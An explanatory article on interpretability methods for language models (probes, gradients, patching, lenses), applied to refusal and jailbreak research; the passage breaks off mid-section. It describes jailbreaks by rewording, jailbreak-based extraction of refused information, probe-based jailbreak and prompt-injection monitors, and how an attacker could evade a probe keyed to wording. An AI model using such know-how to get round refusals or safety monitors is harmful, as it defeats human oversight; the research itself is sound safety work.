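# Linear readouts, gradient sensitivity and causal patching in language models

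## Three ways to measure a layer of a language model

Linear readouts, gradient sensitivity and activation patching are three methods for studying a language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of stages called layers. A linear readout recovers information from the contents of one layer. Gradient sensitivity is the rate at which the model's output changes when those contents change very slightly. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces the contents with those from another run of the model and records the effect on the output. All three methods belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. Safety researchers have used them to study why a model refuses one dangerous request but answers another that asks for the same thing in disguise.

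### From a prompt to an output margin

Suppose a user types "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that." Before the model runs, software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a few formatting tokens, the last of which mark where the assistant's reply starts. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

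Almost all of today's language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The updates come from attention and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "door" can come to reflect the word "neighbour's". The MLP transforms the vector at each position on its own. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the current token. By the last layer, multiplying the stream by one fixed matrix is enough to get the next-token prediction, as *Verbalizable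 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains.

An activation is the state of the stream at one layer and one token position. One of the models tested in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, so a 20-token prompt produces 560 activations, which contain about two million numbers in total.

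The unembedding, a fixed matrix at the end of the model, turns the last vector into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. For the lock-picking question, the relevant tokens are those that open a refusal or an answer. If "Sorry" has a logit of 9 and "Sure" has a logit of 5, the output margin (refusal minus compliance) is 4, which makes "Sorry" about 55 times as likely as "Sure". Experimenters can also pool several openings of each kind. The margin is useful because it can change even when the text doesn't. If a change to the model lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the most likely reply may still be a refusal, but a much less certain one. However, the margin covers only the opening, so it can miss a reply that starts with "Sorry" and then answers the question anyway.

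The experimenter also has to choose a token position. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how well different models recognise danger, takes all its internal measurements at the last token of the prompt. This is a sensible default for studying refusal, because attention gives that position access to the whole prompt and the model predicts the first token of the reply from it.

### Three questions about the same activation

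Take layer 14, then, at the last token of the lock-picking prompt.

A linear probe tests what information can be read from a layer. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For example, a researcher can collect layer-14 activations from many prompts, label each prompt harmful or harmless, and train a probe to predict the label. The probe's accuracy on prompts outside its training set measures how readable the label is from that layer. Because the researcher doesn't change the model, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect those just as readily.

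Gradient sensitivity measures how fast the refusal margin in the output would rise or fall if the activation changed by a tiny amount while the prompt and the rest of the model stayed fixed. One gradient calculation gives the rates for all 3,584 numbers in the activation, without changing each one separately. A larger change in the same direction might have a proportionally larger or smaller effect, or even the opposite effect.

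Patching actually changes the activation, usually by a large amount. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, perhaps "How do I pick a ripe melon?", and saves its layer-14 activation at the last token. The researcher then reruns the model on the lock-picking prompt with the saved activation in place of its own, and the remaining layers compute from it. If the margin drops from 4 to −1, the causal effect of that replacement is −5. Using a different donor prompt, or deleting the activation instead of swapping it, could well give a different effect.

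Much of the patching literature works in the opposite direction and repairs a corrupted run. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which uses three runs. In the clean run, the model gets an intact sentence and predicts the right word. In the corrupted run, noise on the tokens that name the sentence's subject makes the right word less probable. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but the experimenter restores the clean activation at a single token and layer. The effect of restoring that activation is measured by how much the right word's probability recovers.

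An experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows why reading an internal pattern and replacing it are separate tests. Researchers asked Claude, the company's model, to think of a sport silently and then name it. A readout taken just before the answer ranked "Soccer" first, and Claude answered soccer. That was only a correlation, since the pattern could have tracked the choice without affecting the answer. The researchers then replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and Claude answered rugby, which showed that the pattern did affect the answer.

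### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" causes trouble in this literature, because it refers to two different quantities.

In one usage, "sensitive" describes the output. Barez and colleagues use the word this way for saliency maps, which trace gradients from an image classifier's output back to its input to estimate how much the prediction depends on each pixel. Gradient sensitivity, as described above, applies the same method to an activation instead of pixels.

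Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, use "sensitivity" in a different sense, as another name for what they call layer-wise representation divergence. They corrupt the input, for instance with typos in 5% of the characters, and measure how far each layer's activations move from those for the clean text. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, so it is zero when both point the same way. It is computed without using the model's output.

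Divergence can be high where gradient sensitivity is low, and vice versa. A typo might push an activation far in a direction that later layers ignore, where the gradient is close to zero. Or it might barely move the activation, but in the direction in which the refusal margin is steepest. Below, "gradient sensitivity" always means the rate of change of an output margin, and "divergence" is the safer word for the movement of activations when the input changes.

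*SLDR* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, computes a "sensitivity score" by scaling one layer's weights up or down and measuring how the model's refusals change on a dataset for testing excessive refusal. A positive score means that strengthening the layer produces more refusals. Despite its name, the score has more in common with patching than with a gradient, because it measures the effect of a finite change to the weights.

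### Where the methods came from

Gradient maps for image classifiers go back to 2014. Probing became popular soon afterwards, mainly between 2016 and 2019 according to Barez and colleagues. An early paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), introduced the linear classifier probe as a way to follow a network's progress layer by layer. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) moved from observing models to intervening on them. It took from causal inference the idea of a mediator, something that carries the effect of a treatment to an outcome, and treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output, with gender bias as the test case. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (February 2022) introduced causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method, and used it to look for where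 a model stores facts. The most recent method is the Jacobian lens, a readout built from averaged gradients, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

### Jailbreaks, and how to score a prediction

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around refusal, often by rewording the request. For example, the lock-picking question might be reworded as a request for a scene in a novel where a locksmith teaches his apprentice, step by step.

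A jailbreak succeeds when a named model, under stated decoding and according to a stated judge, produces the harmful content requested. The absence of a refusal isn't enough, because the model might write a scene with no usable instructions in it. Decoding is the rule for picking tokens from the scores, and the definition includes it because a rule with some randomness can give a refusal on one try and instructions on the next. The judge, a person or more often another model, decides whether the content is really there.

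The model's name also matters, because whether a prompt is a successful jailbreak depends on the model it is used against. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) needed pairs of prompts in which the original request failed and the jailbreak version worked, as judged by HarmBench, a standard benchmark for such attacks. From one test set, it obtained 225 such pairs for a Llama model and 438 for Gemma-3.

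Researchers who try to predict success from a model's internals usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if an internal measurement scores jailbreak prompts before someone tries them, AUROC is the chance that a random successful prompt scored higher than a random failed one.

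| Prompt | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | succeeded |
| B | 0.7 | failed |
| C | 0.6 | succeeded |
| D | 0.2 | failed |

Pairing each success (A and C) with each failure (B and D) gives four comparisons. A scores higher than both B and D, while C scores higher than D but lower than B. The score ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reversing the ranking here would give 0.25, which is worse than chance but just as informative, because the ranking could be reversed again. A detector's accuracy depends on its alarm threshold and on how common successful jailbreaks are. AUROC doesn't account for either, so an AUROC of 0.75 does not mean that a detector would classify 75% of prompts correctly.

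### Layer profiles

Repeating any of these measurements at every layer gives a layer profile, with one number per layer, usually drawn as a curve from the first layer to the last. Most studies present their findings this way. Profiles allow at least a rough comparison between models, because every transformer has layers in a definite order. They also help anyone who has to choose a layer for installing a detector or editing an activation. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give depth as a percentage, so layer 22 of 32 is at about 69%.

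*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) gives a typical example. It tries to detect jailbreaks from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. One of its features captures how consistently the entropy values rise or fall. On a Llama model, this feature's AUROC was 0.798 at an intermediate layer and 0.718 at the last. On Gemma it fell from 0.796 to 0.458, slightly below chance, while on Qwen3 it hardly changed (0.752 to 0.743). Average entropy, by contrast, did best at the final layer. A layer profile therefore depends as much on the readout as on the layers, and any claim about where the jailbreak signal peaks needs to specify which signal was measured.

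The 2016 probing paper had reported a much more regular pattern, with classes becoming steadily easier to separate up to the last layer. It attributed this to the last layer being trained to force the classes apart. A language model's last layer is trained to predict tokens instead, and there is no obvious reason why it should also be the best layer for detecting whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

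It is natural to expect the three profiles of one model to peak at the same layer. If layer 14 holds the clearest representation of "this request is harmful", later layers presumably take the information from around there, so a small change at layer 14 should move the refusal margin a lot, and replacing the activations there should move it more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) calls the layer where a variable can be read best the "natural candidate" for the layer where a disturbance does the most damage. Labiosa and colleagues similarly remark of their own measurements that undoing the damage from a typo ought to help most where the damage is largest. According to Wang and colleagues, the assumption has also shaped practice, since people who steer models by adding a direction to the activations often choose the layer by probe accuracy.

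In an early test, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* applied its method for rewriting facts at various layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as causal tracing had indicated. This comparison was between two kinds of intervention and involved no probe or gradient. *Refit the Probe* cites later work, from 2023, which found that the layer identified by causal tracing was a poor guide to the best layer for editing.

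A probe needs only stored activations, and a single backward pass gives gradients for every layer, but full patching needs a separate run for each layer and each pair of prompts. If the profiles agreed, researchers could save computation by using probes or gradients instead of patching. In later comparisons by Wang and colleagues, by Labiosa and colleagues, and in *Refit the Probe*, the peaks mostly fell at different layers.

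## What probes and lenses can read from a layer

A readout turns an activation into something a person can interpret, such as the probability that a prompt is harmful or a ranked list of words. A linear probe learns to do this from labelled examples, while a lens decodes the activation into the model's vocabulary.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The researcher runs the model on each one and saves the activation at layer 14 and the last token. With 3,584 numbers per activation, this gives a table of 1,000 rows and 3,584 columns, plus a column of labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). A logistic regression on this table then estimates the probability p that a prompt is harmful:

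p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of 3,584 weights and b is a constant. The probe's weighted sum is w · h. The function σ maps the total, w · h + b, to a probability between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each activation lies. If the label is a quantity, such as an income, the researcher uses linear regression instead.

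The choice of token depends on the label. The last token suits refusal. A researcher might use the tokens of the relevant words for a question about grammar, and the average over all of a sentence's tokens for its tone.

Next, the researcher tests the probe on prompts it was not trained on. This step is essential because a probe with more weights than training prompts can nearly always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test prompts also should not just reword the training prompts. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked a model several questions about each person or town and kept all the questions about one subject on the same side of the train-test split.

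Fitting a new probe at each layer gives a readability profile. Many studies report only the highest score, which slightly overstates the probe's performance because the highest of 28 noisy scores is probably due partly to luck.

### Labels that are readable before any computation

The profile should start at layer 0, which holds each token's starting vector before any attention or MLP update. Leung's blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (2026) shows why with two experiments on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model.

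One experiment trained a probe to tell whether a sentence contained a positive or a negative adjective. None of the adjectives in the test sentences had appeared in training, yet the probe classified every test sentence correctly at layer 0. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar starting vectors, so a probe trained on one also works on the other. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% through all the later layers. These results give no evidence about where the model computes sentiment, because the probe succeeded before the model had processed the sentence.

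Leung then made the label depend on two words. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, so neither the adjective nor the "not" predicted the label alone. The probe now scored 50% (chance) at layer 0, 73% at layer 4, 97% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8. A probe with shuffled labels stayed near chance at every layer, so the original was unlikely to be just fitting noise. The probes in both experiments reached 100%, but only the second experiment shows the layers making a label readable that wasn't readable at layer 0. The test set had only 64 sentences built from templates, so the layer numbers are approximate.

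The baseline needs more care at the last token of a chat prompt. Every prompt ends with the same formatting tokens, so the layer-0 vector there is identical for the lock-picking and melon questions. A probe on that vector will score at chance even if the label is easy to guess from the wording. A fairer baseline uses the starting vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, or a classifier that gets only the text.

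### Reading a layer in the model's own vocabulary

A probe can only detect something the researcher has already thought to label. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the model, as if that layer were the last.

This can work because the final vector equals the layer-14 vector plus all the updates from later layers. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens amounts to setting those later updates to zero:

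logit lens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · U

U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies just before it. The lens gives one logit per vocabulary token. For the lock-picking prompt, it would therefore give logits for "Sorry" and "Sure", and so a provisional refusal margin, at every layer.

On GPT-2, these provisional predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens gave much worse results on other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top prediction was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased toward some words over others, by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

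Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The later updates don't average out to zero, so dropping them removes something the final layer depends on. Also, the way the stream encodes information drifts with depth, and the unembedding matrix only fits the encoding at the end. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = LayerNorm(A h + b) · U

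Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model's weights. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting the next token.

A tuned lens is a probe whose label is the model's own final output, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the output doesn't reflect. But if the lens shows "Sorry" at layer 14, the layer might hold only clues that predict a refusal, and the model might not compute the refusal itself until later. Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens at least relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. This tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

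### The layer at which an answer appears

Rana tracked factual answers across the layers of four open chat models. The questions covered 2,256 facts from Wikidata, such as a person's country of citizenship, and each had one of 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the last-token activations at each layer over all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. This average is the answer's centroid. Readability is the share of test questions whose activation is closer to the centroid of the model's answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the activations so that a few dimensions with very large values would not dominate.

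This readout fits no classifier weights, but it still needs held-out questions. In each model, readability jumped at a single layer.

| Model | Layers in model | Layer of the jump | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
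| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Two controls measure how much of this readability is trivial. When Rana shuffled the answers among questions of the same kind, the readout scored 6–8% in the four models. A readout from the spelling of the question alone, without any language model, reached 11–18%, since a name may hint at a nationality. Readability was already above both controls before the jump. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from associations with the subject's name, before the model has retrieved the fact.

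The centroids follow the model's answer, whether or not it is true. Late in the network, centroids that Rana built from the correct answers identified the correct answer for only 61–75% of questions, compared with 86–94% for the model's own answers. A country's centroid built from questions about people also worked for questions about towns and films. Readability in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94% when Rana removed every direction that the unembedding matrix uses to write the 62 answers, so the readout was not just detecting the word the model was about to output.

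The jump was less abrupt when Rana compared the spread of activations around each centroid with the distance between centroids, without rescaling. This measure rose fastest around the same layer but kept rising for about ten more layers. The jump was much smaller for sports (7–19 percentage points) than for the countries, cities and languages (41–52).

To test whether the models use the centroids, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted the activation from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's. At 90% of the network's depth, this corrected 83–97% of the answers, while a random shift of the same size corrected 2–4%. At every depth tested before the jump, the shift corrected only 0–1%, although the answer was already readable well above chance. Making the early shifts much larger in the smallest model hardly helped. Rana tentatively suggests that the answer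 arrives at the last token only at the jump and overwrites any earlier shift.

### Does readable information predict behaviour?

Grammar is a good test case because linguists can specify both the hidden structure and the right answer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025, EMNLP) compared 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe recovers a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe is trained to project the activations into a smaller space where the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of links it recovers. To reduce the influence of individual word meanings, the researchers subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its later activations. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each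 pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

A model's syntax probe score was a poor guide to its grammatical ability, as measured by BLiMP. The score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP performance between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Two other syntax probes predicted performance no better. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant correlations were for agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. The researchers distrust this result because a control probe with no syntactic target also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

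When models have similar BLiMP scores, a probe has little variation to predict, but the probes also did badly within individual models. On four of the hardest sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had recovered the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of the four, for most models, the probe's success matched the model's on only 40–60% of sentences, close to what chance might give. The study included no interventions, so the models may still use syntactic structure in a form these probes miss.

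Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied one grammatical distinction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Choosing the nearest noun therefore works for "told" but not for "promised". The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. They scored the model's answers, a logit lens and a linear probe on the same choice between the two nouns.

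In all seven models, average accuracy was lowest for the model's answers and highest for the probe, with the lens in between or tied with one of them. In the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B, for example, the answers were 51% accurate, the lens 67% and the probe 83%. The gap between answers and probe was widest in the same model, on questions about "promised" sentences, where the answers were 25% accurate and the probe 90%.

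Part of this ordering comes from the scoring. The lens and probe figures are the best over all layers, and the probe figure is also the best over several combinations of tokens, whereas the figure for answers is an average over two question formats. The probe could also score well by recognising verbs. For example, all eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs that were not in the training data, accuracy on these sentences fell by at least 30 percentage points in six of the seven models, including the one with the widest gap.

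Only the probe on the largest model, Qwen3-14B, passed this test, scoring 94% on unseen verbs. But the gap between the probe and that model's own answers depends on the question format. The model chose the right paraphrase for 58% of the "promised" sentences in one format, but scored 94% and 96% in two others that averaged over the order of the options, which leaves almost no gap.

Lu and colleagues also tried to change the small chat model's answers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations flipped none of the 32 answers they examined, at any strength they tried. Replacing activations with those from another sentence worked better, especially at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. In two models without chat training, the best layers for probing and replacement were nearly the same. The failure of the probe's direction is good evidence that the model doesn't use that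 particular direction, but this probe had relied heavily on verbs, so a better one might have found a direction that changes the answers.

### Information behind a refusal

A chat model's refusal doesn't show whether the model has the information. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied this by asking two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B-Chat for numbers such as the average IQ of a country's population or the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. On average, the models refused 63% of these questions.

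The researchers used jailbreaks to get a number for each country or occupation. Then they gave the model the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name, and saved the activation at the last token. They trained a linear regression to predict the jailbroken answer from that activation. Because the training labels were the model's own answers, many of which have no reliable true value to check against, the probe's accuracy doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

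The correlation between predicted and actual answers on held-out cases exceeded 0.8 in all three models for the average IQ of countries. For occupations, it was around 0.7 for most questions on the larger Gemma model and lower on the other two. Predictions for political leaders and invented people were much worse. In some cases, a probe trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse, also worked on the chat version, so chat training had apparently left much of this information in place and in a similar form.

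Shrivastava and Holtzman go further and argue that the models actively use the information the probes read. They asked the larger Gemma model, again with a jailbreak, to compare pairs of occupations, and turned its choices into a ranking. For IQ and for the percentage of women, the ranking's correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7. This shows that the model's answers are consistent across two kinds of question. But a probe for a country's supposed IQ can succeed by picking up anything correlated with the answers, such as the country's wealth, and its predictions would still match the comparisons. To show that the model uses what the probe reads, the researchers would have had to change the activations and see the comparisons change.

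### When prediction is enough

A good held-out score shows that, for prompts like those in the test set, a weighted sum can extract information about the label from one layer and token position. A poor score doesn't prove the information is absent, since it could be at another token or need a nonlinear readout. Neither result shows whether later layers use the information, which is a serious limitation when trying to explain a model's behaviour.

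A readout may be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information it captures. An operator who wants to stop dangerous requests only needs a score that ranks them above ordinary ones. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers to detect prompt injection, an attack that slips new instructions into the text a model is given, often with nearly perfect accuracy. If a label is already readable at layer 0, the embedding layer, it is harder to study where the model computes that label, but a monitor can flag a request before the rest of the model runs.

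The argument for monitoring depends on showing that a readout predicts behaviour, because readable information doesn't always do so. The syntax probes, for example, failed to predict it. Even when an internal readout does predict behaviour, a simpler measure may work equally well. Rana tried to identify "near misses", wrong answers to open questions where the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice version. The rank of the right answer's centroid gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.82, and the right answer's rank in the model's final output gave 0.77–0.82. Both scores require knowing the right answer in advance, so neither could be used as a live detector.

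Whether a model uses the information a probe reads matters more when someone is trying to evade the probe, as with safety probes for jailbreaks. Suppose a probe detects harmful requests by a feature of their wording that the model ignores when it answers. An attacker can then remove that feature and still get the harmful answer. If the model needs the information to produce the answer, hiding it from the probe is more likely to make the attack fail.

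## What gradients and Jacobians say about a layer

Probes and lenses don't show whether a reply depends on what they read. Gradient sensitivity gives part of the answer.

### The gradient of an output margin

Let m(h) be the refusal margin for the lock-picking prompt when the layer-14 activation at the last token is h. The gradient g is a list of 3,584 rates, one for each number in the activation:

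g = ∂m/∂h = (∂m/∂h₁, ∂m/∂h₂, …, ∂m/∂h₃₅₈₄)

Researchers usually care about a direction, such as the one a harm probe has learned, more than about any single number. For a direction u of length 1, the directional derivative is g · u. A small step of length ε along u changes the margin roughly in proportion:

m(h + εu) ≈ m(h) + ε (g · u)

If the margin is 4 and g · u is 0.5, a step of 0.2 should raise the margin to about 4.1.

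The derivative is largest along the gradient, where it equals the gradient's length, |g|. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the derivative along a random direction is typically about |g|/√3,584, or a sixtieth of the maximum. A probe direction with a tenth of the maximum derivative therefore affects the margin about six times as much as a random direction would.

### How backpropagation computes it

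Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers also use to train neural networks, gets all these rates from one forward pass and one backward pass.

The backward pass starts at the output, where the rates are obvious. The margin rises by 1 for each unit added to the logit of "Sorry" and falls by 1 for each unit added to the logit of "Sure". At the last layer, the gradient is therefore the unembedding vector for "Sorry" minus the one for "Sure", with an adjustment for the final normalisation. The chain rule then converts the gradient at each layer's output into the gradient at its input. Since a layer adds an update F(h) to the stream, the conversion at the last token is:

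g_in = g_out + (∂F/∂h)ᵀ g_out

The first term covers a nudge's direct path along the residual stream, and the second its effect on the layer's own update. Repeating this step down to layer 0 gives the gradient at every layer. Earlier tokens get gradients too, with extra terms for the later tokens that attend to them.

The Jacobian from layer 14 to the final layer gives the rate at which each of the 3,584 numbers in the final activation changes with each of the 3,584 numbers at layer 14, about 12.8 million rates in all. One backward pass gives one row of this matrix, so the whole matrix takes 3,584 passes, which software usually runs in batches. Apart from the final normalisation, the gradient of the refusal margin is the transposed Jacobian times the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The same matrix therefore gives the gradient for any other pair of tokens without another backward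 pass.

### Comparing layers whose activations differ in size

It is tempting to plot |g| for every layer and call the highest point the most sensitive layer. But |g| is the change in margin per unit of activation, and a unit can be a large change at one layer and a tiny one at another. Here is an invented example:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 10 | 100 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.3 | 0.05 |
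| Largest change in margin from a step of 1% of the activation's length | 0.03 | 0.05 |

By raw gradient, layer 5 is six times as sensitive as layer 25. For a step of 1%, layer 25 is more sensitive.

Attention and the MLP work on a normalised copy of the residual stream, in which the activation is divided by its size. A step of fixed length therefore has less effect on a large activation than on a small one. If activations grow with depth, raw gradients will tend to shrink for that reason alone.

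Multiplying |g| by the length of the activation corrects for this and gives the effect of a proportional change. Alternatively, multiplying the derivative along a direction by how much activations vary along it from prompt to prompt gives the effect of a change of a size the model encounters. The two corrections can rank layers differently, because a few dimensions that hardly vary may account for most of an activation's length. Researchers should therefore state how they scaled any profile of gradient sensitivity.

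### Small steps and large ones

A gradient can also serve as a cheap forecast of a patch. If h is the lock-picking activation and h′ is the one from the melon prompt, the forecast is:

m(h′) − m(h) ≈ g · (h′ − h)

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate how much replacing one activation with another would change the margin. It assumes that the margin keeps changing at its initial rate over the whole distance between the two activations, which can be long.

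*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which this assumption fails badly. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filled the gap with a blend of the starting vectors for two countries, and gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

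Far from that threshold, a slight change in the blend has almost no effect on the later activations, so the gradient would be near zero even though completing the change replaces one country with the other. At the threshold, the gradient would be very steep and would exaggerate the effect of a longer step. A gradient accurately describes the effect of very small changes, but finding the effect of a large change requires actually making the replacement.

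### Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts

A gradient also depends on the prompt. For example, a step along a direction that represents France would probably raise the score of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and the score of "French" after "Most people in France speak". A Jacobian from either prompt mixes the direction's general tendency to make the model mention France with how the model uses the direction in that prompt.

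The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, isolates the general tendency by averaging. For each layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers compute one matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. Including later tokens matters because a model may compute a concept well before the concept appears in its output. The prompts were 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, similar to pretraining text. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

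Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the standard calculation more exactly. It sums the effects on all later positions and averages only over the starting positions, leaving out the first 16 tokens and the last one. For passages of equal length, the resulting matrix differs from an average over every pair of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation in the readout removes.

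Averaging gradients over prompts can hide sensitivity. Suppose moving along a direction raises the refusal margin by 0.5 per unit on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. The average is zero, even though the margin is sensitive on every prompt. Jailbreaks may well produce cases like this, since they rely on wording that changes how the model treats a request. A researcher studying one jailbreak therefore needs the gradient on that prompt.

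### Turning an average gradient into a readout

To read an activation, the J-lens multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

J-lens(h) = LayerNorm(J h) · U

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, while the tuned lens uses a trained matrix instead.

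Each token has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. If we ignore the final normalisation, the score for "Sorry" is the dot product of the activation and the "Sorry" vector, and the "Sorry" vector minus the "Sure" vector is the gradient of the refusal margin, averaged over prompts and positions.

The J-lens uses a rate that holds for tiny changes as if it applied to the entire activation. Under certain statistical assumptions, the average Jacobian is also the best linear readout, but real activations don't satisfy them exactly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the J-lens gives useful readings.

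Anthropic's researchers compared the lenses on prompts where the model needs an unstated concept to reach its answer. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only fragments of words before 58% depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward, with "Mars" ranked lower.

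The tuned lens gives the final answer early because it is trained to predict that answer as soon as there are clues to it. A derivative is less prone to this, because a tiny change towards "Mars" doesn't make the model carry out all the reasoning that normally follows from "Mars". In about the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, which is the same for every input.

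Across six kinds of prompt, the J-lens recovered the hidden concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two kinds, including multi-step factual questions. Averaging over as few as 10 prompts was enough for it to beat both. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers see this as a strength, since they designed the lens to find concepts on the way to an answer.

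### Where in the network it works

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives useful readings between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Earlier readouts are mostly noise. Within this range, the same concepts tend to stay near the top from one token to the next, and many of them are neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. After 92%, the readout shows the next token instead.

The early layers may look noisy because the model has not yet formed concepts it can put into words, or because it represents them in a way that an average Jacobian over so many layers can't capture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves the question open. The blended-countries experiment suggests that something does change in the model at this depth, because the abrupt switching also begins at around 38% and the researchers could measure it without the J-lens.

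### Exchanging one concept for another

The test with "Soccer" and "Rugby" changed a word that Claude was about to say. To test concepts that the model uses on the way to an answer, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two concepts in an activation. For "spider" and "ant", the operation is:

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V contains the two J-lens vectors, and c contains the amount of each in the activation. The operation swaps these two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

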